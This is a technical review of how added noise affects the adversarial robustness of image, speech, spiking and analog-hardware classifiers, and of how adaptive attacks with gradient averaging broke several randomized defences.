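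The attacked clouds in the experiment mix many perturbations, so a linear classifier is not necessarily the best one. It is still a reasonable start for FGSM, because one-step perturbations have a simple structure that a linear test can partly detect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, found that a linear classifier can often use a one-step perturbation alone to identify which class of image the attack was aimed at.

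### What a linear test can miss

If a classifier distinguishes clean from attacked activity better than chance on new data, the two distributions must differ, but they may also differ when the classifier does no better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, point out that simple classifiers miss nonlinear patterns, and the back end of a noisy network is itself nonlinear. An overlap near 1 therefore shows that the classifier found no difference, but the back end might still respond to one.

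Small samples also make small differences hard to detect. If each CIFAR-10 cloud had 1,000 points, the test set had 400, and the accuracy of guessing would vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

The ImageNet experiment has a larger problem. The VOneBlock produces about 1.6 million features, which Dapello and colleagues reduced to 5,000 random combinations before training the classifier. This roughly preserves the distances between points but makes a shift much harder to detect in noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, each random combination is as noisy as an original feature, but the 5,000 combinations retain only about an eighteenth of the length of a typical shift. A shift of 18 standard deviations, which a classifier with all the features could detect almost every time, shrinks to one standard deviation and gives an overlap of 0.62.

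*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* proves an extreme version of this. With very many features, a classifier that uses one random projection usually does little better than guessing. The back end of VOneResNet50 receives all 1.6 million features, so the noise probably hides an attack from it less well than the measured overlap suggests. The same problem is milder in the speech network, where the reduction from about 82,000 features to 5,000 shortens a typical shift by a factor of four.

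Dapello and colleagues also checked the overlap without a classifier, by comparing the distances between clean and attacked points in the CIFAR-10 network with the distances within each cloud. The distributions of these two sets of distances overlapped more with strong noise than with weak noise.

When there are many noisy features, distances are a poor guide to whether clean and attacked samples can be separated. With 65,536 features and a noise standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two clean samples averages about 131,000 and typically varies by about 700. An attack that shifts the feature vector by 10 standard deviations adds only 100, which is small compared with that variation. Yet a linear classifier based on the direction of the shift would almost never be wrong.

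The attack was also weak, because each FGSM step used the gradient from a single noise draw. Dapello and colleagues wanted varied samples, not the most damaging ones. PGD with gradients averaged over noise draws might shift activity further in the directions that affect the back end.

Linear capacity also misses changes in the early layers of deep networks because it stays close to its minimum there, as Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) note in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*. Their extension of the measure gives each region of the space its own linear classifier, and it showed that early layers were already untangling the classes. A similar analysis of the VOneBlock could show whether a nonlinear back end can separate clouds that appear entangled under the linear measure.

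The direction of the main result still holds, because larger perturbations are easier to detect by any of these tests. But the measured overlap cannot establish the perturbation budget at which noise stops hiding an attack.

### The best amount of noise

Stronger noise hides larger perturbations, but it also hides the differences between classes. Dapello and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 network at a range of noise levels, attacking it with 64 PGD steps and 64 gradients per step. As the noise increased, the activity for clean and attacked images overlapped more, the class clouds grew wider and clean accuracy fell. Accuracy under attack rose and then fell, so the most robust network had an intermediate amount of noise.

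The earlier example of two classes with one image each, 4 apart, shows why. Suppose an attack can shift the features by 1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the table gives the best possible clean accuracy, the most that any attack could lower it, and the accuracy guaranteed under attack.

| σ | Best clean accuracy | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 68.3 | 31.7% |
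| 1 | 97.7% | 38.3 | 59.4% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 19.7 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 9.9 | 59.2% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 5.0 | 54.9% |

The guarantee is highest near σ = 2. A real network can do better than the guarantee, and its best noise level may differ. If the attack can shift the features by 2, halfway to the other image, no amount of noise guarantees more than 50 per cent.

The peak does not appear with every kind of noise. When Dapello and colleagues used noise with variance proportional to each unit's activity, accuracy under attack rose and then levelled off, without falling at high noise levels. They suggest this is because the noise depends on each unit's activity. Silent units receive no noise, so the back end may still be able to use the pattern of silent units to recognise an image.

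The best noise level also depends on what the network must withstand. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) took a small network that classifies pictures of clothing and added noise shaped like the shifts that attacks cause. Raising the noise variance from 0.5 to 2 per feature, the highest level tested, increased accuracy from 45 to 55 per cent under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.10. But it lowered accuracy on motion-blurred images from 70 to 64 per cent, and stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

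### A hearing model with noise after the cochlea

These effects also occur in the speech network, so they are not limited to images or to V1 filters. The network's first stage imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. It splits a two-second recording into 211 frequency bands and tracks the loudness of each over time. The model adds Gaussian noise to these values and passes them to a ResNet50, which identifies the word in the middle of the recording from 793 options.

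Dapello and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 0.03 to 0.5. Robustness peaked at 0.125, where the average signal was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise. This is close to the ratio of 1 in the Gaussian VOneResNet50, although they set the noise in that model by matching it to the signal, not by testing robustness.

At its best noise level, the noisy network was only slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than an adversarially trained version. Under ℓ2 attacks, the adversarially trained network was the most robust. Averaging more than eight gradients per step did not make the attacks more effective, but all the attacks were versions of PGD.

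This network also shows most clearly what training noise does, because Dapello and colleagues measured its geometry with the noise on and off. With the noise off, its image clouds resembled those of the adversarially trained network and had a high capacity in the late layers. Their capacity was much lower with the noise on, as in VOneResNet50. The same difference appeared with random perturbations.

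The high capacity with the noise off suggests that training with noise made the later layers suppress small changes. This would explain why, even without noise at inference, the network stays more robust than an ordinary one.

### Later geometric studies

Results from a VOneNet suggest that training with noise does not always produce the same geometry as adversarial training. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the path that a network's activity takes during a video. Curvature here is the average angle between one frame-to-frame change and the next, which is zero for a straight path. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts. In the VOneNet, the path became straighter up to the noise layer, where its curvature jumped far above that of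 the raw pixels.

Much of that jump is a mathematical effect of independent noise. The noise in each frame enters the change from the previous frame and the change to the next frame with opposite signs. If the noise is much larger than the real changes, the angle between successive changes is about 120 degrees, whatever the video shows.

In the more informative test, with the noise off, the curvature after the V1 stage was lower than before but still rose, so training with noise had not made the back end straighten videos. Harrington and colleagues conclude that adversarial training itself, not robustness alone, produces straight paths. This differs from the result for the speech network, but the measures differ too. Curvature depends on natural changes between frames, while the image clouds show the response to small perturbations.

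*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) found that training noise smoothed a network's features in a much simpler experiment, where small networks learned XOR, a task in which the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. Adding noise to the inputs during training made the outputs change more gradually near the class boundaries and reduced the warping of the features there. This is consistent with Bishop's result that training noise penalises steep slopes.

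The direction of the noise also affects the geometry. Noise of the same strength can make two classes harder or easier to distinguish, depending on whether it points along the difference between them. In *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built 99 toy networks with the same average responses but different amounts and directions of noise. Standard measures based on average responses could not distinguish the networks, but a measure that included the noise could.

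How far features move under attack can also be a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared small digit classifiers with three kinds of adversarial training and no noise layers. The networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack used to train them also had the features that moved furthest under attack. This was partly because their training attack was much weaker than FGSM at the same nominal budget. Under FGSM at the largest budget, they lost 72 points of accuracy, compared with 33 for the networks trained on FGSM, and their features again moved further.

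## Varying the size, position and correlation of the noise

VOneNet draws the noise for each unit independently, but in the brain the activity of different neurons is often correlated. Preble and colleagues tested whether correlated noise protects better, using noise with the same correlations as the shifts in activity that attacks cause. In a small network, this noise protected better than independent noise of the same total variance, but worse than adversarial training. Their results, together with experiments on spiking networks and analog chips, suggest that the strength and position of the noise matter at least as much as its correlations.

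### Noise shaped like an attack

The network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and it classifies the small grey pictures of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST collection. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Attack the training images, and record how far each attack shifts the activity of every unit in a chosen layer.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these shifts. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit's shift, and the other entries show which units tend to shift together.
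4. Freeze all layers up to the chosen one, and add Gaussian noise with this covariance to its activity.
5. Retrain the later layers on clean images with the noise on.

Preble and colleagues compared three versions of the noise, all scaled to the same average variance per unit. "Full" noise uses the whole matrix. "Diagonal" noise keeps a separate strength for each unit but drops the correlations. "Identity" noise is independent and equally strong in every unit. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 0.16, or about 41/255, with noise of variance 2 after the second layer.

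| Attack | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Single gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

AutoPGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. The paper's text gives 55 per cent for full noise under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.166, but it gives the same figure for a budget of 0.10, so the table is more likely to be right.

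The shape of Gaussian noise should matter because the mathematical bound on an attack's effect depends on how large the shift is compared with the noise in the same direction. Take a layer of 100 units with an average noise variance of 2, and an attack that shifts the activity by a length of 3. Independent noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 in every direction, so the attack can change the probability of an answer by at most 0.71. If half of the total variance lies along the direction of the shift, the standard deviation there is 10 and the bound falls to 0.12. But this leaves less noise in the other directions, where an equally long shift could change the probability by up to 0.86. Shaped noise therefore works only as long as attacks shift the activity in the expected directions.

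### Equal variance but unequal strength

Noise of equal variance can disrupt a network by different amounts. When Preble and colleagues modelled the noise on adversarial attacks, networks with full noise had a clearly higher loss after retraining than networks with diagonal or identity noise. Full noise therefore behaves like stronger noise. This is unsurprising, because attacks shift activity in directions that change the answer, and noise in those directions also makes the classes harder to separate.

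Stronger noise also helped against gradient attacks. A variance of 2 per unit worked best, which is large for a network whose units have outputs between −1 and 1. When Preble and colleagues did not scale the kinds of noise to equal variance, identity noise did best against AutoPGD, probably because it then had the largest variance. A fairer test of shape, which the paper does not include, would adjust each kind of noise until all of them reduced clean accuracy by the same amount, and then compare accuracy under attack.

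The results for ordinary image damage are better evidence that shape matters. Here Preble and colleagues modelled the noise on the shifts that a particular kind of damage causes, at a variance of 0.5 per unit. The loss after retraining was then nearly the same for all three kinds of noise, but the accuracies were very different:

| Damage | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
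| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| A black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Lower contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Blurring or rotating an image does not depend on gradients, so the noise cannot have helped by misleading a gradient-based attack. The later layers must have learned to ignore the patterns of activity in the noise, although they never saw a blurred or rotated image during retraining. But noise modelled on one kind of damage rarely helped with another, except between similar kinds such as two types of random speckle, or brightness and snow.

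### Early and late layers

Noise gave the most protection in the convolutional layers and the least in the fully connected ones. The first two layers were best against AutoPGD, but the best shape was different in each. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.10:

| Noise | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49% | 54% |
| Diagonal | 56% | 37% |
| Identity | 50% | 26% |

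In the first layer, diagonal noise generally did best at every budget below 0.2. At 0.2, the largest budget tested, full noise did better. The highest accuracy in the table comes from uncorrelated noise, so a designer who can add noise to the first layer may gain little from measuring a full covariance matrix, but correlations become important in the second layer.

Preble and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that attacks may affect individual units in the first layer and groups of units in later layers. This seems plausible because each layer combines the outputs of many units in the previous layer, so a change to a few pixels spreads to units that then shift together.

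Noise in late layers may do badly partly because fewer layers can adapt to it. The method freezes every layer up to the noise, so five layers can adapt to noise in the first layer, but only one can adapt to noise in the fifth. Retraining the same number of layers in each case would separate this effect from the effect of the noise's position.

Preble and colleagues also tried the method on a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them. They added noise after its first block and attacked it with PGD on CIFAR-10. The best variance was 1 per unit at a budget of 4/255 and 4 per unit at 8/255, and at these levels full noise was significantly better than the other shapes. They did not vary the position of the noise in this network.

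### Transfer between attacks

Noise modelled on one adversarial attack also protected against others. Noise shapes taken from AutoPGD, PGD and the single-step attack were almost interchangeable. A shape taken from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, worked about as well against gradient attacks at small budgets but less well at large ones.

The method does not need adversarial examples. Preble and colleagues also measured how the activity shifts when they add random Gaussian noise to the pixels, and used the covariance of those shifts instead. Under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, this gave an accuracy of 69 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for noise modelled on AutoPGD itself. At a budget of 0.18, it gave 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent.

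A likely explanation is that the early layers amplify some patterns of pixels much more than others, so random noise and attacks both shift the activity mainly along the amplified patterns. If so, adding this noise to the second layer is roughly equivalent to adding noise to the pixels. The paper's comparison with pixel noise fits this explanation. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 did about as well as full noise at small and moderate budgets, but worse at large ones. Full noise combined with weaker pixel noise did better than either alone.

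Adversarial training was still the stronger defence. Under PGD at a budget of 0.10, a network trained with 80 per cent adversarial images reached 74 per cent accuracy, while the network with full noise reached 57 per cent.

### How the attacks limit these results

Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws. They also do not make clear whether they computed the test attacks on the noisy networks or on the original network without noise. Either way, the reported accuracies are probably too high.

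If they attacked the noisy networks using one noise draw per step, the noise made the attack's gradients somewhat unreliable. This effect can be large, because averaging the gradient over several draws roughly halved the accuracy of Stalder and colleagues' noisy networks. It could also favour full noise over the other shapes, since full noise is concentrated in directions that strongly affect the answer and so may make the gradient vary more from draw to draw.

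If they instead attacked the original network, there was no randomness to average, but the test was easier in another way, because the attacks would have shifted the activity mostly in the directions that the noise covers best. The shape of the noise came from attacks on the same frozen layers. An attacker who knew the noisy network could search for perturbations that shift the activity in directions with less noise. The transfer results do not test this, since none of those attacks was designed to avoid the noise.

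The advantage of correlated noise under attack is still unconfirmed. A PGD attack on the finished noisy network, with enough noise samples drawn at each step, would largely settle whether the advantage is real.

### Learned noise and correlations without noise

Earlier methods learned the noise during training. Parametric Noise Injection, from 2018, adds independent noise to a network's activity or weights and learns the noise's strength. Colored Noise Injection, from 2020, also learns correlations and adds the noise to the weights. One problem with this approach is that noise usually raises the ordinary training loss, so training can lower the loss by weakening the noise. Preble and colleagues avoid this by measuring the shape of the noise and fixing its total variance. Their method also uses only information from the layer that receives the noise, which makes it more plausible as a model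 of the brain.

Correlations may help a little even without noise. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, built a layer that adjusts its activity in 16 small steps until each unit's activity roughly matches the value predicted from the other units. This limits an attack's ability to change units separately. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.10, the layer raised accuracy under attack from 7.7 to 12.7 per cent. On handwritten digits it was slightly worse than an ordinary network at the smallest budget and slightly better at larger ones. These gains are much smaller than those Preble and colleagues report for noise, although the networks and attacks differ.

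### Feedback and random silencing

Noise can also affect how much a network benefits from other components, such as top-down feedback. The visual cortex has many top-down connections, which carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro et al., 2025) studies how such feedback interacts with dropout, which randomly silences units.

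They trained small networks that process each CIFAR-10 image over ten time steps. Some had connections from the last convolutional layer back to the first. The others had wider layers instead, so that both kinds had about 1.6 million weights. They trained half of each kind with dropout, which set each unit's output to zero with a probability of one half. Each of the four combinations had ten networks.

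On images with random pixel noise, feedback improved accuracy in networks trained with dropout but reduced it in networks trained without dropout. On adversarial images, networks with both feedback and dropout were again the most accurate, but feedback also helped networks trained without dropout when the perturbations were large. The abstract's claim that feedback helps only networks trained with dropout is therefore too strong.

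The adversarial test was also weak. Greco and colleagues computed each perturbation with a single gradient step on a separate two-layer network and tested all the other networks on the same perturbed image. Even the networks with neither feedback nor dropout classified well over a quarter of the images correctly at a budget of 0.05, which is larger than 8/255. PGD usually brings ordinary CIFAR-10 networks close to zero accuracy at 8/255. The experiment therefore measures how well the networks handle perturbations made for a different model, and an attacker who knew the networks could do much more damage.

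To find out why combining feedback with dropout helped, Greco and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the first layer's activity varies in. Dropout greatly increased this number in networks without feedback, but not in networks with it. They conclude that feedback restricts the activity to a smaller set of patterns, while dropout stops the network from relying on particular units. This explanation fits the results, although they did not test whether reducing the number of directions is enough to make a network more robust.

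### Spiking networks with random inputs

In a spiking network, units communicate through brief pulses called spikes, as neurons do, and the network processes each image over several time steps. Direct encoding gives the network the same pixel values at every step, while Poisson encoding turns a pixel of brightness x into a spike with probability x at each step. The variance of this noise is x(1 − x), which is largest for a mid-grey pixel and zero for a black or white one, whereas the variance of true Poisson noise grows with the mean.

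*Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can produce any level of noise between that of Poisson encoding and none. It multiplies a pixel's brightness x by a whole number N, randomly rounds the result up or down with probabilities that keep the average equal to x, and divides by N. If x is 0.3 and N is 2, for example, the network receives 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The variance is at most 1/(4N²). Setting N to 1 gives Poisson encoding, and setting it to 255 removes the noise, because image files store brightness in steps of 1/255.

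The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network with eight time steps and an attack budget of 8/255.

| Encoding | Clean | Single step | PGD, 50 steps | AutoPGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.9% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N = 2 | 87.4% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Poisson | 81.7% | 18.1% | 14.7% | 29.1% |

More noise raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean images. At N = 8, accuracy under every attack was close to zero. The same network with direct encoding and adversarial training at 2/255 was 14.1 per cent accurate under 50 steps of PGD, about the same as with Poisson encoding, and 89.8 per cent accurate on clean images. Combining Poisson encoding with adversarial training, at N = 2, raised accuracy under this attack to 20.8 per cent.

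On both noisy encodings, ten steps of AutoPGD did less damage than a single gradient step. Su and Kempe's noisy networks showed the same anomaly under AutoAttack, which contains AutoPGD. The AutoPGD figures are therefore misleading, and the PGD column is the table's best estimate of robustness.

The noise is too weak to hide an attack of this size completely. Averaged over eight steps, Poisson encoding gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of 0.18, while the attacker can change the pixel by only 0.03. But if the attacker changes all 3,072 values of the image, the combined shift is nearly ten standard deviations, and an ideal back end could detect it almost every time. The remaining accuracy must come from what the network learned, or from the attack's failure to find the best perturbation.

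The attack may be unreliable for several reasons. Liu and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over repeated passes, although a single pass already includes eight draws of the noise. Random rounding also has no usable derivative, so the gradient computation has to treat it as if it left the pixel unchanged. The spikes need a similar approximation. Liu and colleagues tried several and reported the most damaging result, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

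Spiking networks can look robust even without added noise. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one undefended design resisted attacks about as well as several dedicated defences. The paper links this to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. A zero can mean that a pixel doesn't affect the network's output, but it can also come from the approximation used for the spikes, and then a better attack might still succeed.

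### Noise in analog chips

Some hardware is inherently noisy. Analog in-memory chips store a network's weights as the electrical conductance of memory cells and multiply by passing signals through them, which saves energy but makes the results slightly inexact. Studies such as *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of hardware. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues at IBM later tested a real chip in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024). Their CIFAR-10 network was 84.3 per cent accurate on the chip, compared with 88.4 per cent for the original in software.

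Before moving the network to the chip, they retrained it with simulated noise on the weights, which made it harder to attack. Running it on the chip made it even more robust to PGD, Square Attack and an attack that changes a single pixel. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a similar benefit from training for the faults of another analog device, even with limited knowledge of which faults would occur in use.

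Lammie and colleagues then used a simulation of the chip to compare different kinds of noise, each strong enough to lower clean accuracy by 5 per cent. Noise added to a layer's outputs protected better than noise on its weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise has the same strength whatever the input. Similarly, plain noise protected Su and Kempe's scattering network much better than noise that shrank with each unit's activity.

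On average, the protection was the same whether the chip drew its noise once, when it stored the weights, or again for every pass. Noise drawn only once can still mislead an attacker who prepares the attack on a copy with a different draw, so the result is evidence that the protection works without changing gradients only if the attacker knew the exact draw in the network under attack. The paper does not make clear whether the attacker knew it.

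Lammie and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the real chip. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each block of memory cells to work out the weights it actually held, recorded the inputs to every layer and used a software copy to compute the gradients. These attacks succeeded more often than attacks prepared on the simulation, but less often than attacks on a digital version of the network. Part of the chip's apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker not knowing its exact weights. Averaging gradients over repeated passes, which the paper does not describe, could reduce the remaining robustness too. Lammie and colleagues expect the benefit to decrease as engineers make analog chips more precise.

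### Faults during training

Hardware can also supply noise only during training. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on a graphics processor at its lowest stable voltage, so that its arithmetic contained small random errors. For two of the networks, this lowered the voltage from 1.031 to 0.806 volts and power consumption by 39 per cent. The finished networks ran at normal voltage and were deterministic, so the attacker had no random gradients to average.

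Under a 100-step PGD attack, the networks trained at low voltage were more accurate than matching networks trained at normal voltage. This held for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and for both ordinary and adversarial training. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks.

It is hard to see how such small errors could have this effect. Omidi and colleagues repeated a multiplication a billion times and found that nearly all the errors changed only the less significant digits of a number. Running a trained network at low voltage barely affected its accuracy. The researchers propose that the errors build up over millions of training steps and smooth the network. But in Bishop's analysis of input noise, the smoothing penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise, so very weak noise should smooth very little.

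Chance could explain part of the difference. A tiny error early in training can change the final network, as a new random seed does, and the paper does not report how much robustness varies between repeated runs. The results are consistently in the same direction, which makes this explanation less likely. Training each network several times at both voltages would show whether the gain is larger than the normal variation between runs.

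## Attacks designed for random defences

Most of the accuracies reported so far were measured against standard attacks, often run by the defence's own designers. Outside researchers who adapted an attack to a particular random defence have often cut the defence's accuracy to a small fraction of the published figure. Randomness hinders attackers who can only send images to a model and read its outputs, but the benefit depends on how many queries they can make and what counts as a success.

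### Random defences from 2018

Three of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on randomness. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in every layer, with odds that depend on each unit's activity. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took one gradient step and used one draw of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. They also had to work around exploding gradients, which occurred because the defence divides by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031, or about 8/255.

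Another defence rescales each ImageNet picture to a random size and places it at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 pixels. Its designers tested an attack that averages over a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and the network was 32.8 per cent accurate under that attack. They called an attack over a larger set computationally impossible. However, an attacker does not need to try all of the roughly 12,500 combinations, because a fresh random sample at every step gives the right gradient on average. Athalye and colleagues used fresh samples and lowered the accuracy to zero. The designers' attack had failed because its perturbations worked only for the fixed set.

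The remaining defence altered images in ways that were random and impossible to differentiate, for example by rebuilding them from patches of other images. Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with a second technique, in which they applied the alteration as usual but ignored it when computing the gradient. This works because the alteration changes the image only slightly. Accuracy fell to zero at the smallest budget the defence's designers had tested.

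An attack on a random model may succeed on some draws and fail on others. Athalye and colleagues therefore repeated two of their tests and counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times. The resizing defence still had zero accuracy, and activation pruning had less than 10 per cent. Nearly all the robustness of these defences came from misleading gradients, and the noise at inference gave very little protection at this perturbation budget. VOneNet's designers averaged gradients from the start, so its published figures do not have this particular flaw.

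### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A later defence looked much stronger. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks had no adversarial training.

The design borrows from biological vision. It shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise to each copy, enlarges the copies and adds more noise. The released code also jitters the copies and changes their contrast and colours at random. A single network receives all the copies together, and small linear classifiers make predictions from several of its layers.

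A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so each layer's top class scores zero. Then, for each class, it subtracts that class's highest score across the layers. The class's final score is the third highest of its resulting values, so one or two layers with extreme scores cannot decide the result.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it on 100 images from each collection. The fourth, fifth and sixth rows each add something to the attack in the row above.

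| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaging | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The final figure for CIFAR-10 is about what random guessing would achieve. With 100 images, it is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which does not change the conclusion.

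On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores in a copy of the model, attacked the copy, and then tested the perturbations on the real model. CrossMax uses only a few of the scores at a time and switches abruptly between them, which is probably why its gradients guide attacks so poorly.

The noise also mattered, probably more than the 5-point drop in the averaging row suggests. An attack with 500 steps already averages out some of the noise, and the next row includes attacks with up to 100 gradients per step. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random draw.

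The original evaluation had seemed convincing partly because the gradients looked meaningful. If an attacker starts from a blank image, does not limit the size of the perturbation and aims for the class "cat", the result has cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, which suggested that the attack was working. Zhang and colleagues show that a network can have interpretable gradients but very little robustness.

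A simple test could have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then ran the original evaluation's attack. The attack should have succeeded every time, but it found an adversarial example in only 60 per cent of cases.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own evaluation was also wrong. It ran the attack in several stages and measured the perturbation in each stage from the end of the previous one instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake. The corrected version, which gives the figures above, also includes results from a second team that had tested the defence separately. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

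### What the warning signs can miss

Athalye and colleagues' warning signs are departures from what a working attack should do. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one, a large enough budget should bring accuracy down to zero, and extra steps should help until the search converges. The signs are good at detecting an attack that fails badly, but they can miss one that the noise has only weakened. Popovic and colleagues showed this with Parametric Noise Injection, the defence that learns how much noise to add to its weights or activity. Its designers had reported that it passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training as its designers had, and trained the same network without noise for comparison. These are some of the results at 4/255, with 25 gradients per step in the last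 column:

| Noise | Clean | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| On weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| On weights, one strength per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| On activity, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

All five versions of the noise tested on this network improved accuracy under ordinary PGD but reduced it below the noise-free baseline when the attack averaged its gradients. The same happened at 2/255. PGD still worked reasonably well against the noisy networks, which would explain why none of the warning signs appeared.

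One possible reason the noise made the networks less robust is that it also interfered with the attack during adversarial training, so the networks learned from weaker adversarial examples. Their higher accuracy on ordinary images fits this explanation, because weaker adversarial training usually reduces that accuracy less.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with gradient averaging to the checklist, but they warn that even this may not catch every case.

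### A front end that masks gradients without noise

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a case with no noise to average over. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the denoiser with tiny updates for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser is fully differentiable and hardly changes the image, yet gradient attacks on the combined network mostly failed.

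They also tested random ensembles, which choose one of three networks at random for every query. The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. In the last column, the attacker ignored the front end when computing gradients.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD ignoring the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
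| Three ordinary networks, chosen at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three networks with front ends, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The usual checks work for a single network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does far more damage than PGD, and accuracy stays above zero even when the budget covers the whole brightness range. But Square Attack is not a reliable check for the random ensemble, because random choice alone weakens the attack. In the third row, choosing at random among three undefended networks raises accuracy under Square Attack from 1 to 76 per cent, although plain PGD still breaks the ensemble without gradient averaging. Combining the front ends with a random choice makes both kinds of attack fail, even though the ensemble has almost no real robustness.

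The gap was even larger when the classifiers behind the front ends had some adversarial training. One such ensemble was 90.8 per cent accurate under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack together. Its accuracy was 18.2 per cent when the attacker prepared the perturbations on the classifiers without the front ends.

Plain PGD worked on the three ordinary networks because they shared a design, so a perturbation that fooled one usually fooled the others. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different designs, with adversarial training but no front ends. The ensemble trained at 2/255 had 64 per cent accuracy under plain PGD and 29 per cent under AutoAttack with averaging. Averaging matters more when the random versions of a model differ more from each other.

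### Oscillatory predictive learning

These results help in judging a claim in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026). The paper's network is made of oscillators, each of which is an arrow of fixed length that can rotate in a circle. The arrows start in random directions, and over several time steps the image and the neighbouring oscillators turn each arrow. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the class labels.

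The network, which had no adversarial training, was 86.8 per cent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 76.6 per cent under the "rand" version of AutoAttack and 76.1 per cent under 100 steps of PGD with five gradients per step.

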